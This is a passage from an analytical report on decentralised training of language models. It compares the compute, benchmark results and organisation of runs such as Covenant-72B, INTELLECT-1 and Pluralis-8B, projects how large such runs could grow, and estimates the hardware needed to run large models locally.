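It is also hard to plan the compute for an open run. Covenant AI got fewer participants than it expected, so it needed more training steps to reach its target number of tokens. It accommodated the extra steps by holding the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters, steady for 13,500 steps in the middle of the run. The whole run took 6,190 rounds of about 21 minutes each, or roughly three months if nothing interrupted it.

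### How good the models are for that compute

Lidin and colleagues compared three decentralised models with three that developers had trained in data centres: two of Meta's LLaMA-2 models and K2, a 65-billion-parameter model from the open research project LLM360. The models differ in many other ways, so a cleaner way to measure the effect of decentralisation on performance would be to train the same model on the same text in a data centre. The table gives each model's percentage of correct answers and its training compute, calculated from the formula.

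| | INTELLECT-1 | LLaMA-2-7B | Consilience 40B | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 6e22 | 8.4e22 | 2.9e23 | 4.8e23 | 5.5e23 | 8.4e23 |
| ARC-Challenge | 44.8 | 45.1 | 31.1 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 71.8 | 73.8 | 55.8 | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| PIQA | 77.4 | 78.7 | 76.1 | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 43.8 | 44.2 | 35.2 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
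| HellaSwag | 70.3 | 76.2 | 63.7 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande | 63.3 | 69.4 | 57.0 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| MMLU | 32.7 | 41.7 | 24.2 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |

The two ARC tests and OpenBookQA consist of school science questions, while PIQA, HellaSwag and WinoGrande test everyday common sense. Random guessing would score about 25% on MMLU and 50% on PIQA and WinoGrande.

Covenant-72B's most impressive result is its MMLU score, 1.5 points above LLaMA-2-70B's. But LLaMA-2-70B did better on five of the seven tests, and on three of those it led by 3.7 to 5.4 points. Lidin and colleagues think these differences come mainly from the training text and recipe rather than from training over the internet. That is plausible, but the comparison cannot confirm it.

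Covenant-72B also took the lead on MMLU only at the end of its training. After 1.09 trillion tokens of ordinary web text, it scored 62.5, below both K2 and LLaMA-2-70B. Covenant AI then trained it on 14.2 billion tokens of better text, including instructions, code, mathematics and synthetic web pages. This raised the MMLU score to 67.1 and changed the other six scores by less than a point each. This is a common and legitimate way to finish pre-training, but the gain came from about 1% of the text, so it is evidence for the value of good data. Other models usually generate synthetic text, so some of the gain may be a form of distillation.

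The comparison is also with an old model, LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in July 2023, about two years and eight months before Covenant AI published its results. If algorithms and data improved by 1.57x a year, the slowest of the published rates, a developer in March 2026 could have matched LLaMA-2-70B with about 2.5e23 FLOP, or with 4.5e22 FLOP if they improved by 3x a year. Covenant-72B used about twice the first amount and eleven times the second for a roughly similar result. We can't tell how much of this excess comes from compressed updates and how much from a plain training recipe.

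Fine-tuning for conversation did not bring Covenant-72B close to current models either. The chat version scored 26.3% on MATH, ahead of K2's 19.1% and LLaMA-2-70B's 10.7%. The smallest model that DeepSeek distilled from R1, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 83.9%. The test conditions differed, and much of the difference in scores reflects Covenant AI's choice to leave reasoning traces out of its fine-tuning data. Still, someone who wants a model for mathematics would do far better to download DeepSeek's small model, which is also much cheaper to run.

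INTELLECT-1 is best compared with LLaMA-2-7B, which used 40% more compute. LLaMA-2-7B did better on all seven tests, though by two points or less on four of them. The result is more favourable to INTELLECT-1 on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks. INTELLECT-1 scores about 98, close to Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which Alibaba trained with similar compute at around the same time. That suggests a modest loss from decentralisation, but Alibaba's model specialises in programming, and a single match is weak evidence. INTELLECT-1 had up to 14 DiLoCo replicas, and Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one replica to eight lowered performance by the same amount as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5.

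Consilience did worse than INTELLECT-1 on every test despite using nearly five times the compute, and its MMLU score is no better than guessing. Part of its training text was code, which these tests don't cover. Lidin and colleagues tested a checkpoint from the first run of what they describe as an ongoing project, so later versions may be better. They also work on a competing project, but they tested the models under a common protocol and named the exact versions, so their results are easy to check. Whatever the cause, Consilience's results are a reason not to judge a run by its parameter count.

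Avraham and colleagues measure the quality of Pluralis-8B by its training loss. The final loss was 2.41, which cannot be compared with the loss of models trained on other text. They found a small gap between Pluralis-8B and a cluster run, but the comparison covers only the first 27,000 of 60,000 steps.

Pluralis also ended the run with the learning rate still high. It had set the schedule for 154,900 steps, enough for one pass through its text collection, FineWeb-Edu, but stopped at 60,000, when the learning rate was about 63% of its peak. Developers normally bring the rate close to zero before they finish, which lowers the loss. The final figure therefore probably understates what the same method could achieve in a completed run.

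### Who contributed the machines

INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B pooled small data-centre clusters. An INTELLECT-1 participant contributed eight H100s. Covenant AI let anyone register, but a participant needed a server with eight B200s, which costs hundreds of thousands of dollars to buy. Participants could rent one instead, so they did not have to be large companies, though they could not take part with an ordinary computer.

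Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 participants over the whole run, using identifiers on the Bittensor blockchain. They call this a lower bound because an identifier can pass from one owner to another, but the count could also be too high because one person may hold several identifiers. Covenant AI's system rewarded people for useful updates, so many participants may have been closer to paid suppliers than to volunteers.

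Pluralis-8B was much more accessible. A contributor needed one graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory and a good connection. Pluralis excluded most data-centre chips to show that its system could work without them. In total, 176 operators contributed 330 machines, although Pluralis admitted only about 60 at a time.

Many contributors were probably using servers, their own or rented, rather than home computers. Of the 330 machines, 55% had gaming cards (the RTX 4090 or RTX 5090), 22% had the L40S, a data-centre card that Pluralis allowed, and the rest had professional workstation cards. Owners of the older gaming cards dropped out over time, and by late June only about 40% of the active machines had gaming cards. The median machine had 504 gigabytes of ordinary memory, many times what a home computer has.

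Pluralis supplied a large part of the computing itself. It ran all 24 machines in the model's first and last stages, which together had 30% of the network's rated computing speed, and four machines in each of the five middle stages. If those 20 were the same type as the other 24, Pluralis provided about 56% of the total rated speed. It also trained the model alone for the first 5,000 steps.

More people wanted to join this run than Pluralis could use. Computers at 612 internet addresses asked for a place, and 208 of them got in at least once, after a median wait of 5.8 hours. 89% of refusals came when the run was already full. Pluralis kept a limit on places partly because adding replicas to a stage makes it harder to keep them all in agreement.

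Contributors' cards were also idle much of the time. During a stable part of the run, cards in the middle stages were busy 42% to 50% of the time, compared with over 80% in the stages that Pluralis ran alone. Pluralis had put more machines in the middle stages than it needed, so that training would not slow when some left.

This partly explains why the run reached only 63% of the efficiency of a centralised H100 cluster. Avraham and colleagues define efficiency as the number of tokens a network processes per unit of its machines' rated speed. The 63% therefore measures how well the run used its hardware, and does not include any loss in how much the model learned from each token.

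On their figures, the whole Pluralis-8B network processed about 170,000 tokens a second. An H100 running at the efficiency of the centralised baseline would process about 6,600, so 26 of them in one cluster could have matched the network. Renting those chips for 40 days at $3 an hour each would have cost about $75,000. Pluralis showed that scattered machines can together train a model that none of them could train alone, but one modest startup could have bought the same amount of computing.

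Counting contributors can also hide how much a run depends on a few of them. Pluralis-8B had 176 operators, but around step 40,000 a large group of machines left at the same moment. Avraham and colleagues suggest that one operator may have withdrawn or that a computing provider may have failed. The training loss rose briefly and recovered within a few thousand steps.

### What remained central

Kryś and colleagues distinguish two forms of centralisation. In algorithmic centralisation, the model's replicas synchronise through a single server. In operational centralisation, an organisation tells each machine what to do and monitors its status. Neither covers control over the model's design, which matters just as much in judging whose model it is.

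Covenant-72B had little algorithmic centralisation, because every participant downloaded the selected updates and averaged them itself. But participants exchanged updates through accounts with Cloudflare, a large American internet company. Cloudflare could have interrupted the run by closing those accounts, although Covenant AI could presumably have moved to another storage company. A validator also selected which updates to use in each round.

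Covenant AI made the important decisions about the model. It chose the design and the training text, and changed the learning rate during the run. When progress stalled late in training, it reduced the size of the outer step from 1 to 0.65, which helped. It then fine-tuned the model for conversation separately from the network. Contributors could decide whether to lend their machines, but the paper describes no way for them to influence what the model learned or how Covenant AI fine-tuned it. But they could keep the model, since each held a full copy and Covenant AI published the weights under an open licence.

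Pluralis controlled more of the operation itself, although its run was easier to join. It calculated all the averages, ran the first and last stages, and stored the saved copies from which new machines started. It also issued short-lived credentials, so it could remove a participant by refusing to renew theirs. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized" in this respect and describe training without central orchestration as a goal.

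Pluralis also calls its run permissionless. No person reviewed each application, but its server had to approve every machine before it could take part. The word fits Covenant-72B better, since participants could register on a public blockchain, but that run's hardware requirement kept out far more people than Pluralis's server did.

Pluralis-8B needed only modest hardware because it split the model across many small machines, but a model split this way depends on a few reliable machines, which is why the run was centrally controlled. In Covenant-72B, a participant could continue alone if another left. No run has yet combined hardware requirements as low as Pluralis-8B's with a network that could continue without its organiser.

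Prime Intellect and Nous Research decided who could join INTELLECT-1 and Consilience. Approving participants makes training easier, because the organiser has less reason to fear false updates. It also meant that neither run tested whether strangers could train a model together, even though the machines were far apart and communicated over the internet.

### Reinforcement learning on pooled machines

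INTELLECT-2 had 800 nodes, far more participants than the early pre-training runs. Its compute is a poor guide to its ability, because Prime Intellect started from QwQ-32B, which Alibaba had built on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Pre-training that base model took seven times as much compute as pre-training Covenant-72B. INTELLECT-2 could therefore be a strong model even if the pooled machines had contributed nothing.

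INTELLECT-2 should be judged by how much it improved on its base model, QwQ-32B. According to Kryś and colleagues, Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested several reasoning models in 2025 and found that INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than QwQ-32B. If so, the network worked technically, but the training did not improve the model's performance on those tests.

Kryś and colleagues are careful about the cause. The decentralised procedure may have been at fault, for example because some machines worked with outdated versions of the model. But the problem could also lie in methods that are used for reinforcement learning in data centres too. Alibaba had already trained QwQ-32B with reinforcement learning, which left less room for easy gains. Small differences between reasoning models are also hard to measure. A year's AIME competition has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises a model's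 score by 3.3 points. A convincing test would repeat the training in one data centre and give both models the same problems many times.

Kryś and colleagues estimated in mid-2025 that startups working on decentralised training had raised about $145 million. They also cited Prime Intellect's goal of matching o3, then OpenAI's leading reasoning model, by the end of that year. At the end of December, Epoch AI still listed INTELLECT-2 as the largest decentralised reinforcement-learning run.

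Although Prime Intellect is committed to decentralised AI, it trained INTELLECT-3, a larger successor and its most ambitious model of the year, in a centralised setting. Epoch AI mentions this without giving a reason. The simplest explanation is that renting a cluster avoids the delays and discarded work of a public network, though Prime Intellect may have had other motives. Epoch AI thinks the success of INTELLECT-3 prepares the way for larger decentralised runs, because it used the same kind of asynchronous training. The run shows that Prime Intellect can manage reinforcement learning at a larger scale, but not that hundreds of independently owned machines could have done the work.

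## Estimating how large decentralised training could become

Covenant-72B, the largest decentralised pre-training run with a published total, used about 1/42 of the compute of the reference run. In December 2025 Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20x a year, while frontier runs were growing about 5x a year. The decentralised runs were still around 1,000 times smaller than the largest frontier runs, such as the one for xAI's Grok 4. Epoch AI calculated that if both rates held, decentralised runs would catch up around the middle of 2031.

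The time to catch up is

t = ln(G) / ln(g_d / g_f)

where G is the gap, and g_d and g_f are the yearly growth factors of decentralised and frontier training. A gap of 1,000x and rates of 20x and 5x give 5.0 years, slightly less than Epoch AI's figure. Its figure fits a gap of about 2,000x, which may be closer to the truth, since Grok 4's roughly 5e26 FLOP was about 1,700 times as much as Consilience's 2.9e23.

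The result depends far more on the growth rate than on a difference of half a year. The table uses Covenant-72B's 4.8e23 FLOP in March 2026 as the starting point for estimating the date of a GPT-4-scale run, and a 1,000x gap as the starting point for estimating the time to catch up.

| Yearly growth of the largest decentralised run | First run of 2e25 FLOP | Time to catch a frontier growing 5x a year |
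|---|---|---|
| 20x | Mid-2027 | 5 years |
| 10x | Late 2027 | 10 years |
| 5x | Mid-2028 | Never |
| 3x | Mid to late 2029 | Never |
| 1.7x | Early 2033 | Never |

### Growth in 2026

The runs of 2026 fall well short of the trend. If the largest decentralised run had grown 20x a year from the end of 2025, it would have reached 4e24 to 8e24 FLOP by early November 2026, depending on whether we start from Consilience or from the top of Epoch AI's range for 2025. Covenant-72B used between a sixteenth and an eighth of that. It was already training when Epoch AI made its projection, and Pluralis-8B, which came later, was much smaller. The record rose only 1.7-fold from Consilience to Covenant-72B.

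One slow year doesn't disprove a five-year trend, because records come in jumps and somebody may be training a larger model without publishing its size. But the trend started with very small training runs. Dividing the top of Epoch AI's range by 600,000 gives a run of about 1e18 FLOP in 2020, which a single H100 could complete in under an hour. Researchers could scale up a run that small many times over just by borrowing more machines, whereas another 20-fold increase now would require thousands of data-centre chips.

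Slow connections probably did not limit the size of the runs. Epoch AI considers how far existing techniques could extend INTELLECT-1's method. Sending 4 bits per number instead of 8, and only a quarter of the numbers, would make each exchange eight times smaller, so the same connections could serve a model eight times as large. At the Chinchilla ratio, the amount of training text grows in proportion to the model, so training would take 64 times the compute. If the machines also kept computing while they exchanged updates, the model could be twice as large again, which would take another 4 times the compute. Together these steps would raise training compute from INTELLECT-1's 6e22 FLOP to about 1.5e25 FLOP, close to the reference run. Nobody has tested all of them together at that scale, but Covenant AI has used stronger compression than this on a 72-billion-parameter model.

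The number of machines looks like a tighter limit. Epoch AI estimated that Covenant AI's network, Templar, ran at 9e17 FLOP per second, about 300 times slower than a frontier data centre. That estimate seems too high. At that speed the network would have performed 7.8e24 FLOP in 100 days, but training Covenant-72B used only 4.8e23 FLOP over roughly three months. The average speed was therefore about 6e16 FLOP per second, or 9e16 if we include the updates that Covenant AI discarded. Epoch AI's figure is probably the chips' theoretical peak speed. Compared with the average speeds, a frontier data centre is 3,000 to 5,000 times faster.

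### Three comparisons for the supply of computers

To see how many machines a decentralised project might attract, Epoch AI looked at the largest volunteer computing project, the largest cryptocurrency network and the world's stock of AI chips.

The volunteer project is Folding@home, in which people lend their computers to simulate how proteins move. At its peak it reached 2.43e18 FLOP per second. At that rate it would perform 2.1e25 FLOP in 100 days (8.64 million seconds), almost exactly as much as the reference run. *Decentralized Training Looms* (Long, 2024), an essay published by Pluralis, gives the peak as 1.2e18 FLOP per second at full precision, which would halve the total.

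Folding@home held that speed only briefly, in the spring of 2020, when people joined to help with Covid-19 research, and Long notes that its normal capacity was much lower. Its work was also easier to share, because each computer could simulate its own piece and send back the result, while machines that train a model have to keep exchanging updates. Memory would be a problem too. A standard model at the reference scale has about 420 billion parameters, and training it takes about 6.7 terabytes of memory for the parameters, gradients and optimiser alone. That would fill 280 graphics cards with 24 gigabytes each, so no volunteer could hold a copy at home.

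Pluralis-8B gives a more direct estimate of how many such machines a GPT-4-scale run would need. It used about 104 machines to perform 3.1e22 FLOP in 40 days. At the same speed per machine, performing 2e25 FLOP in 100 days would take about 27,000 machines. Pluralis-8B received requests to join from computers at 612 internet addresses.

The size of the Bitcoin network suggests a much higher upper limit. Bitcoin "miners" earn new coins by competing to guess numbers that meet a mathematical condition. Epoch AI values their equipment at about $30 billion, based on a network speed of 943 exahashes (billion billion guesses) a second and a building cost of $30 million for each exahash per second. The same money would buy an AI site of about one gigawatt, which could perform around 3e27 FLOP in a training run. That is 150 times the compute of the reference run and six times the compute used to train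 Grok 4.

However, none of that equipment can train a model, because mining chips don't perform floating-point operations. Someone would have to spend the $30 billion again on different hardware. Miners also need little memory and only a slow connection, so they can set up wherever electricity is cheapest. And the network can check a guess almost instantly and pay automatically for a correct one, whereas Covenant AI had to test updates on samples of text to see whether they were useful.

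Long makes the same comparison in terms of electricity, which makes Bitcoin look far larger. Miners used about 150 terawatt-hours in 2022, or 17 gigawatts on average. Long concludes that a single protocol has already brought together about 100 times as much computing power as the largest centrally controlled pools. But on Epoch AI's figure of $30 billion, mining equipment costs under $2 million per megawatt, while AI data centres with their chips cost around $24 million per megawatt at the prices in Epoch AI's study of a 10-gigawatt training run. Seventeen gigawatts of AI computing would therefore cost about $400 billion. Money is the better measure of what contributors might be willing to invest, and it supports the lower ceiling.

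The chips already exist in large numbers. Epoch AI counted Nvidia, Google and Amazon AI chips equivalent to 15.7 million H100s. The largest single data centre held less than 2% of that total. One percent of the total, running at 40% of top speed for 100 days, would perform about 5e26 FLOP, as much as Grok 4's training. At the same speed and over the same period, the reference run would need about 5,800 H100s, or one chip in 2,700.

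But an idle chip is available only if its owner agrees to lend it. Most of these chips belong to companies that could rent them out or use them for their own work, and that also compete with any model the network produced. Chips that are idle for only a few hours at night are even less useful, because a new machine in Pluralis-8B needed about seven hours before its work counted. The stock of chips is large enough for a GPT-4-scale run, but we can infer little from it about how many owners would join one.

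Epoch AI concludes from the comparisons with Folding@home and Bitcoin that decentralised runs could use 50 to 5,000 times more compute than they did in 2025, and that growth at the current rate could last three to six years. The second conclusion doesn't follow from the first, because at the current rate of 20x a year, a 50-fold increase takes 1.3 years and a 5,000-fold increase takes 2.8. Decentralised training would reach the Bitcoin ceiling of 3e27 FLOP in late 2028. If frontier training compute grows 5x a year, it would be at about 5e28 FLOP by then, 16 times as much. To catch up in 2031, decentralised projects would have to attract far more hardware than Bitcoin has.

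### What is lost as replicas multiply

A network of many small machines also gets less learning out of each operation. Going from one DiLoCo replica to eight already costs a factor of 1.5 in training compute, in the experiments by Charles and colleagues (2025) that Epoch AI cites. If every further eightfold increase cost another factor of 1.5, the loss for n replicas would be

loss = 1.5^(log₈ n) ≈ n^0.195

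That gives a factor of 2.25 for 64 replicas, 3.8 for 1,000 and 6 for 10,000. A network of 10,000 replicas would need 1.2e26 FLOP to match a 2e25 FLOP training run on one cluster.

Epoch AI calls this a naive extrapolation, and it extends a result from eight replicas far beyond that number. The true loss could easily be larger, since increasing the number of replicas from 8 to 64 hardly improved the model in the original DiLoCo experiments.

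Batch size also limits how many replicas are useful. At each step, a model benefits from a larger batch of text only up to a point, called the critical batch size. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, the 10-gigawatt study, uses a rule in which this size grows with the square root of the total training text. It estimates a critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens for a run on 2,000 trillion tokens. The same rule gives about 70 million tokens for the reference run, which uses 8.4 trillion. If 10,000 replicas shared that batch, each would get 7,000 tokens per step, less than two of the passages that Pluralis used. Larger shares would keep the machines busier but add little to what the model learns.

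Splitting the model between machines reduces this loss, because many machines then share one copy of the model. If a copy of the reference model fills 280 cards, 27,000 machines hold only about 96 copies, and the formula gives a loss of 2.4x. If each machine could hold its own copy, the loss would be 7.3x.

But a long chain of machines would be slowed by network delays and would often lose machines. If the delay between neighbours is assumed to be 50 milliseconds, a passage would spend 28 seconds travelling through 280 machines and back. The machines could work on other passages in the meantime, but they would have to wait for the last ones before each update. That wait would matter because a whole training step took only about 50 seconds in Pluralis-8B. If machines left as often as contributors' machines did in that run, a 280-machine chain would lose one about every 20 minutes. Using fewer,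 larger machines would reduce both problems, but fewer people could then contribute.

### Why anyone would contribute

Decentralised projects have so far offered contributors tokens (tradable digital coins), a share in the model, or the satisfaction of helping. Folding@home shows that goodwill can attract many contributors in an emergency, but a startup's language model seems unlikely to draw the same response.

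Payment could in principle cover a contributor's costs. A sponsor has no reason to pay contributors more in total than a cluster would cost for the same work. For Pluralis-8B that limit was about $75,000, or $18 a day for each of the 104 machines. A graphics card that draws half a kilowatt uses $1.20 of electricity a day at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. Someone with a suitable idle computer could therefore make a profit, at least before the sponsor deducts the cost of checking the work and of the learning lost between replicas. The gain would be much smaller for someone who had to buy or rent the machine.

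The sponsor still has to fund the reference run, even if the machines are pooled. At $3 an hour for an H100, the run would cost roughly $40 million in a cluster. Decentralised-training startups had raised about $145 million by mid-2025, which would pay for three or four such runs if they spent it on nothing else.

Tokens let a project pay contributors without first raising all the money, as Covenant AI did through Bittensor, but they are worth only what buyers will pay for them. Speculation can support a token's price for a while, as it has for other digital coins. To continue paying contributors in the long run, the project needs a source of income, and a model that anyone can download for free is a poor source.

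Pluralis proposes that contributors share ownership of a model that none of them holds in full, so that users must pay the network for access. This arrangement gives contributors the strongest reason to join, and if it works, it could fund much larger runs than donations can. It would also limit the spread of the model and add the least to the supply of open-weight models, because nobody could download the model and run it privately.

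Long is more optimistic. He argues that pooled machines can use cheap sources of power too small for a data centre, such as landfill gas, and that they avoid cooling costs, which he puts at about 40% of a data centre's operating expenses. A machine's low utilisation also matters less if its owner uses it for other things anyway. Above all, he thinks price is secondary, because the best model attracts most of the users and a network could assemble enough computing power to train it.

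The savings Long describes are real but small. Electricity for a GPT-4-scale run costs around $1 million, so cheaper power cannot make up for large losses elsewhere, and Long concedes that small devices may do less work per watt. His larger argument depends on the comparison with Bitcoin, which grew because of its incentives, yet he leaves the design of incentives to later essays. He also has a clear interest in the answer, because Pluralis was founded to build such a network.

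### What a donated cluster can do

Open models can also be trained on a donated cluster. Marin is an open project that David Hall and Percy Liang started at Stanford University in 2024, and its engineers now work for Open Athena, a nonprofit. In August 2026, Marin began training a mixture-of-experts model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active for each token. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), the foundation of Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, and his wife Lori donated the computing.

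Marin finished pre-training on 18 trillion tokens on 5 November, nearly four weeks before the announced date. The formula 6 × N × D puts its training compute at 2.5e24 FLOP. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), a Chinese article about the launch, reports a planned total of 2.7e24 FLOP for slightly more text. By either figure, the run used at least five times as much compute as Covenant-72B and about an eighth as much as the reference run.

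The difference from Covenant-72B comes mostly from the number of chips. Marin had 768 of Nvidia's GB200 chips for about 80 days of training (Dial, 2026, *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*). The participants in Covenant-72B had roughly 195 similar chips at a time, if each contributed the minimum of eight. Marin got only about 1.5 times as much training out of each chip per day. Its efficiency was modest, at 21.5% of the chips' top speed (Wojdyla, 2026, *Expert parallelism at hero scale*). Marin's chips came from a single gift, which provided about four times as many as Covenant AI's whole network of paid contributors. Assuming a GB200 rents for $5 an hour, the gift was worth about $7 million.

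The central cluster also gave Marin more freedom in designing the model. Wojdyla calculates that training a 535-billion-parameter model takes almost 8 terabytes of memory, before counting the intermediate results. A Covenant-style participant with eight B200s has about 1.5 terabytes, so it would take six of them to hold one copy. As with DeepSeek-V3, the mixture-of-experts design needs less computing, which a pooled network is short of, but more memory and traffic. Some researchers have tried placing different experts on different machines, which would ease the memory problem, but no one has done this over the internet at a size near Marin's.

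Unreliable machines can create a lot of work, as Marin found when training an earlier 32-billion-parameter model. Its one full-time employee used spare chips that their owner could take back at any time. Hall recalls in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026) that one person was not enough to look after such a run, and that the project eventually switched to a stable set of chips. By 2026 Marin had ten full-time staff, and Hall describes the new run as almost boring. Hardware still failed, but the system recovered by itself. Part of the improvement came from more staff and better software rather than from the cluster.

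Completing pre-training doesn't show how good the model is. Before the run, the team published a forecast of how well the model would predict text, based on runs 300 times smaller, but its usefulness will depend more on its abilities after post-training. The closest evidence on those abilities comes from Snowball, a smaller Marin model that took about 1.2e23 FLOP to pre-train, a quarter as much as Covenant-72B. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) puts Snowball nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. That is Marin's own assessment, but it suggests that a small open team with a steady supply of chips can stay fairly close behind the leading open models.

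Marin publishes its weights, data recipe and code, so its results spread as widely as those of any decentralised project. But it is not independent, because it could not have trained this model without its donor. Pooled training would matter most to a group that no donor will support and no cloud company will serve, but such a group would also struggle to persuade thousands of strangers to lend it their machines.

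### Companies that link their own sites

The largest companies are paying to overcome the distance between data centres. Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt study describes a hypothetical company that cannot get enough power in one place, so it builds data centres beside 23 existing American gas plants, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and connects them with about 4,800 kilometres of private fibre. The study calls this "decentralized", but it is distributed training because one company owns the whole network.

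The sites would hold about 3.7 million chips and perform 5e28 FLOP in 100 days, 2,500 times the reference run. That could train, for example, a model with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active, on 2,000 trillion tokens. At the critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens, training would take 1.8 million updates, or one every 4.8 seconds. Epoch AI aims to keep each exchange to a quarter of a second or less, so the run would last at most about five days longer even if exchanges never overlapped with computation.

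A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network. The rest of the time goes into sending the gradients:

72 trillion × 16 bits / 6 million billion bits per second ≈ 0.19 seconds

This requires a connection 100 million times faster than a typical home upload. Yet the whole network would cost about $410 million, with $290 million for fibre and $120 million for switches. That is less than 1% of the $90 billion the buildings would cost, and the chips would cost another $150 billion.

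Because the sites exchange full gradients after every step, they train the model exactly as a single data centre would. They avoid compression and the loss from replicas drifting apart. Low-communication methods would let a company use cheaper links, but the scheme works without them.

Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer one large campus where they can get the power. Long links add points of failure, each site needs its own permits, and a future training method might require more communication than the links can carry. But a request to connect more than 200 megawatts to the American grid can take over 55 months, and utilities are wary of building for a single very large customer that might go bankrupt. Companies are already preparing to spread training runs across multiple sites. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter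 model between two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* reports that Google introduced a network in 2026 for workloads too large for one data centre, and that Cisco and Marvell are developing equipment for links between regions.

This removes one of the advantages hoped for from decentralised projects. Long expected central data centres to run into limits that a scattered network could avoid. But if companies can spread out their own sites for less than 1% of the construction cost, a power shortage at any one place will not stop frontier AI from advancing while pooled networks catch up.

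### How large a run to expect by the end of 2028

If the largest decentralised run grows by 1.7x to 5x a year from Covenant-72B, it will reach between 2e24 and 4e25 FLOP by the end of 2028. The low end assumes that the slow growth of 2026 continues, and would leave decentralised projects at about the size Marin has already reached. The high end is twice the reference run and would need about as many machines as Folding@home had at its peak, working for several months. A GPT-4-scale run, which falls between the two, is possible by 2028 but less likely than not, because it would take around 750 servers like those in Covenant-72B, which used an average of 24.

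Contributors would need a new reason to join a much larger run. If a network found paying users for a jointly owned model, contributors might buy hardware specially for it, as Bitcoin miners did, and growth could return to 10x or 20x a year. An early sign would be a network that pays its contributors from customers' fees instead of investors' money or newly issued tokens. Without customer revenue, anyone who can raise $40 million for a GPT-4-scale run will usually be better off renting a cluster.

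A pooled run of 2e25 FLOP would produce a model that performs like one trained on a single cluster with about 5.5e24 FLOP. With 750 replicas, the formula for lost learning reduces the effective compute by a factor of 3.6.

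## Who can run a model once it exists

Training a GPT-4-scale model takes thousands of chips for months. Running the finished model takes far fewer, but someone who downloads the weights still needs enough memory to hold them:

memory = parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory

People who run large models on their own machines usually compress the weights to about 4 bits per parameter, which reduces quality somewhat. Epoch AI puts the average size of such weights at 0.54 bytes per parameter, slightly more than half a byte because the file also contains tables for decoding the weights. Working memory mostly holds a cache of intermediate results for every token in the conversation, so that the model doesn't have to recalculate them for each new token. Epoch AI allows about 7 gigabytes for a cache of 8,000 tokens and 2 gigabytes for the software.

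A 72-billion-parameter model such as Covenant-72B has 39 gigabytes of weights at 4 bits and needs about 48 gigabytes of memory in total, so two 32-gigabyte gaming cards could run it. Training one copy takes about 1.2 terabytes.

Kimi K3, the model in the dispute over distillation from Claude, has 2.8 trillion parameters, so its weights would take up 1.5 terabytes at 4 bits. They would fill the memory of a server with eight B200s, the minimum that each Covenant-72B participant had to provide. That would leave no room for working memory, so an operator would need two such servers. The weights alone would fill 48 gaming cards with 32 gigabytes each.

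A machine running a mixture-of-experts model has to hold the whole model in memory, even the parts that a given token doesn't use. For DeepSeek-V3, the weights take up 362 gigabytes at 4 bits. Memory is expensive, and in May 2026 Epoch AI found that it made up nearly two-thirds of the component costs of AI chips.

### On one consumer machine

Epoch AI measured how long it takes for frontier performance to become available in models that run on a single gaming card. Nvidia's RTX 4090 can hold a model with about 27 billion parameters at 4 bits, and the newer RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500, can hold about 40 billion. Using data up to August 2025, Epoch AI fitted one trend line to the best open-weight models within these limits and another to the best models of any kind. The first line trailed the second by an average of 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, 7.3 months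 on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), 7.4 months on GPQA and 12.4 months in users' votes on Chatbot Arena.

OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on GPQA in December 2024, and EXAONE 4.0 32B, a small model from the South Korean company LG, scored 74% seven months later. Google's Gemma 2 27B came out a year after the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and users rated it slightly higher. By that measure, a model that could run on a gaming graphics card matched GPT-4's performance about 15 months after GPT-4 was first released.

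The longer lag in users' votes may better reflect what people experience. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to optimise small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in practical use may exceed the lag in test scores. However, small models were gaining 125 points a year on Chatbot Arena while frontier models were gaining 80, so the gap was closing by that measure.

Long answers also reduce the size of the model that fits in a GPU's memory. Epoch AI notes that reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens per answer, which would increase the cache to about 16 gigabytes. An RTX 5090 would then hold about 25 billion parameters instead of 40 billion. Developers can shrink the cache, but the published lags still apply better to short questions than to long tasks.

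A more expensive computer can hold much larger models. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracks the best open-weight model that fits on a MacBook Pro with 128 gigabytes of memory. Between May 2024 and May 2026, its score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 10 to 47. The laptop's maximum memory stayed the same, so the gain came from better models and stronger compression. The latest of these models, DeepSeek V4 Flash, fits only with many of its weights compressed to about 2 bits, and it may perform worse in that form than its index score suggests. The article describes the rise as intelligence doubling every 10.7 months, but twice the score on this index doesn't mean twice the intelligence.

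An office can also combine computers it already has to run a model. According to New Atlas, a program called Anyway Systems runs a 120-billion-parameter OpenAI model on no more than four computers over a local network, though its answers may be slightly slower.

### Renting a machine or paying by the token

Someone who wants to run K3 privately could rent the two servers. If each B200 costs $5 an hour, 16 of them cost $80 an hour, or about $58,000 for a month of continuous use. A small company could afford that, but someone who asks a few questions a day would pay mostly for idle chips.

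Hosting companies avoid this waste by serving many customers at once. An H100 can read about 3.35 terabytes of weights a second and must reread the model's weights for each token, so with a 4-bit model of 72 billion parameters it can generate at most 86 tokens a second for a single user. If the H100 costs $3 an hour, a million tokens for that user would cost about $10.

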